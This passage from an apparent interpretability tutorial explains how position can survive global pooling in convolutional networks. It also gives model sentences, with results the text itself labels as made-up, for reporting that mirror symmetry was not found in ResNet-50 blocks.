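Position can even survive averaging over the whole grid. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) attributes this to the channels, which together encode position. In the earlier bright-spot example, averaging removed the information about which side the spot was on because the layer had only one channel, which responded the same way at both positions. A researcher relying on a symmetry should therefore test the real network for it, for example by shifting the inputs and comparing the activations.

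### Sentences for reporting a missing peak

A report of a missing peak should name the networks, data, score and detection limit, and claim no more than the tests support. The example sentences below use made-up results for mirror symmetry, measured as one number per photograph. The last one reports failed training, which is the strongest claim that experiments alone can support in place of "cannot". A proof that a network cannot encode a feature needs no dataset or detection limit, but it must state its conditions.

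| What the researcher found | Model sentence |
|---|---|
| No match by this score | "On 10,000 ImageNet photographs, debiased linear CKA with mirror symmetry stayed below the permutation threshold in all 16 blocks of one ResNet-50. The test detects a feature with 3% of a block's variance in 95% of trials." |
| Not linearly readable | "On 2,000 held-out ImageNet photographs, ridge regression on each of the 16 blocks of one ResNet-50 predicted mirror symmetry no better than chance. The test detects a correlation of 0.10 in 95% of trials." |
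| Not recovered by stronger probes | "Probes with one and two hidden layers, trained on unpooled activations from one ResNet-50 for 8,000 ImageNet photographs, had correlations with mirror symmetry no higher than chance on 2,000 others. They detect a hidden product with 5% of a block's variance in 95% of trials." |
| Not learned under this training | "In ten ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet from different starting weights, ridge regression predicted mirror symmetry no better than chance on 2,000 held-out photographs. The test detects a correlation of 0.10 in 95% of trials, and up to 26% of such networks could still have a readable trace." |
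| Not learned when trained on the feature | "In 40 training runs on up to 50,000 ImageNet photographs, ResNet-50 did not learn to output mirror symmetry. Its highest correlation on 2,000 new photographs was 0.04, below the detection limit of 0.10, while the same settings gave 0.95 for average brightness." |
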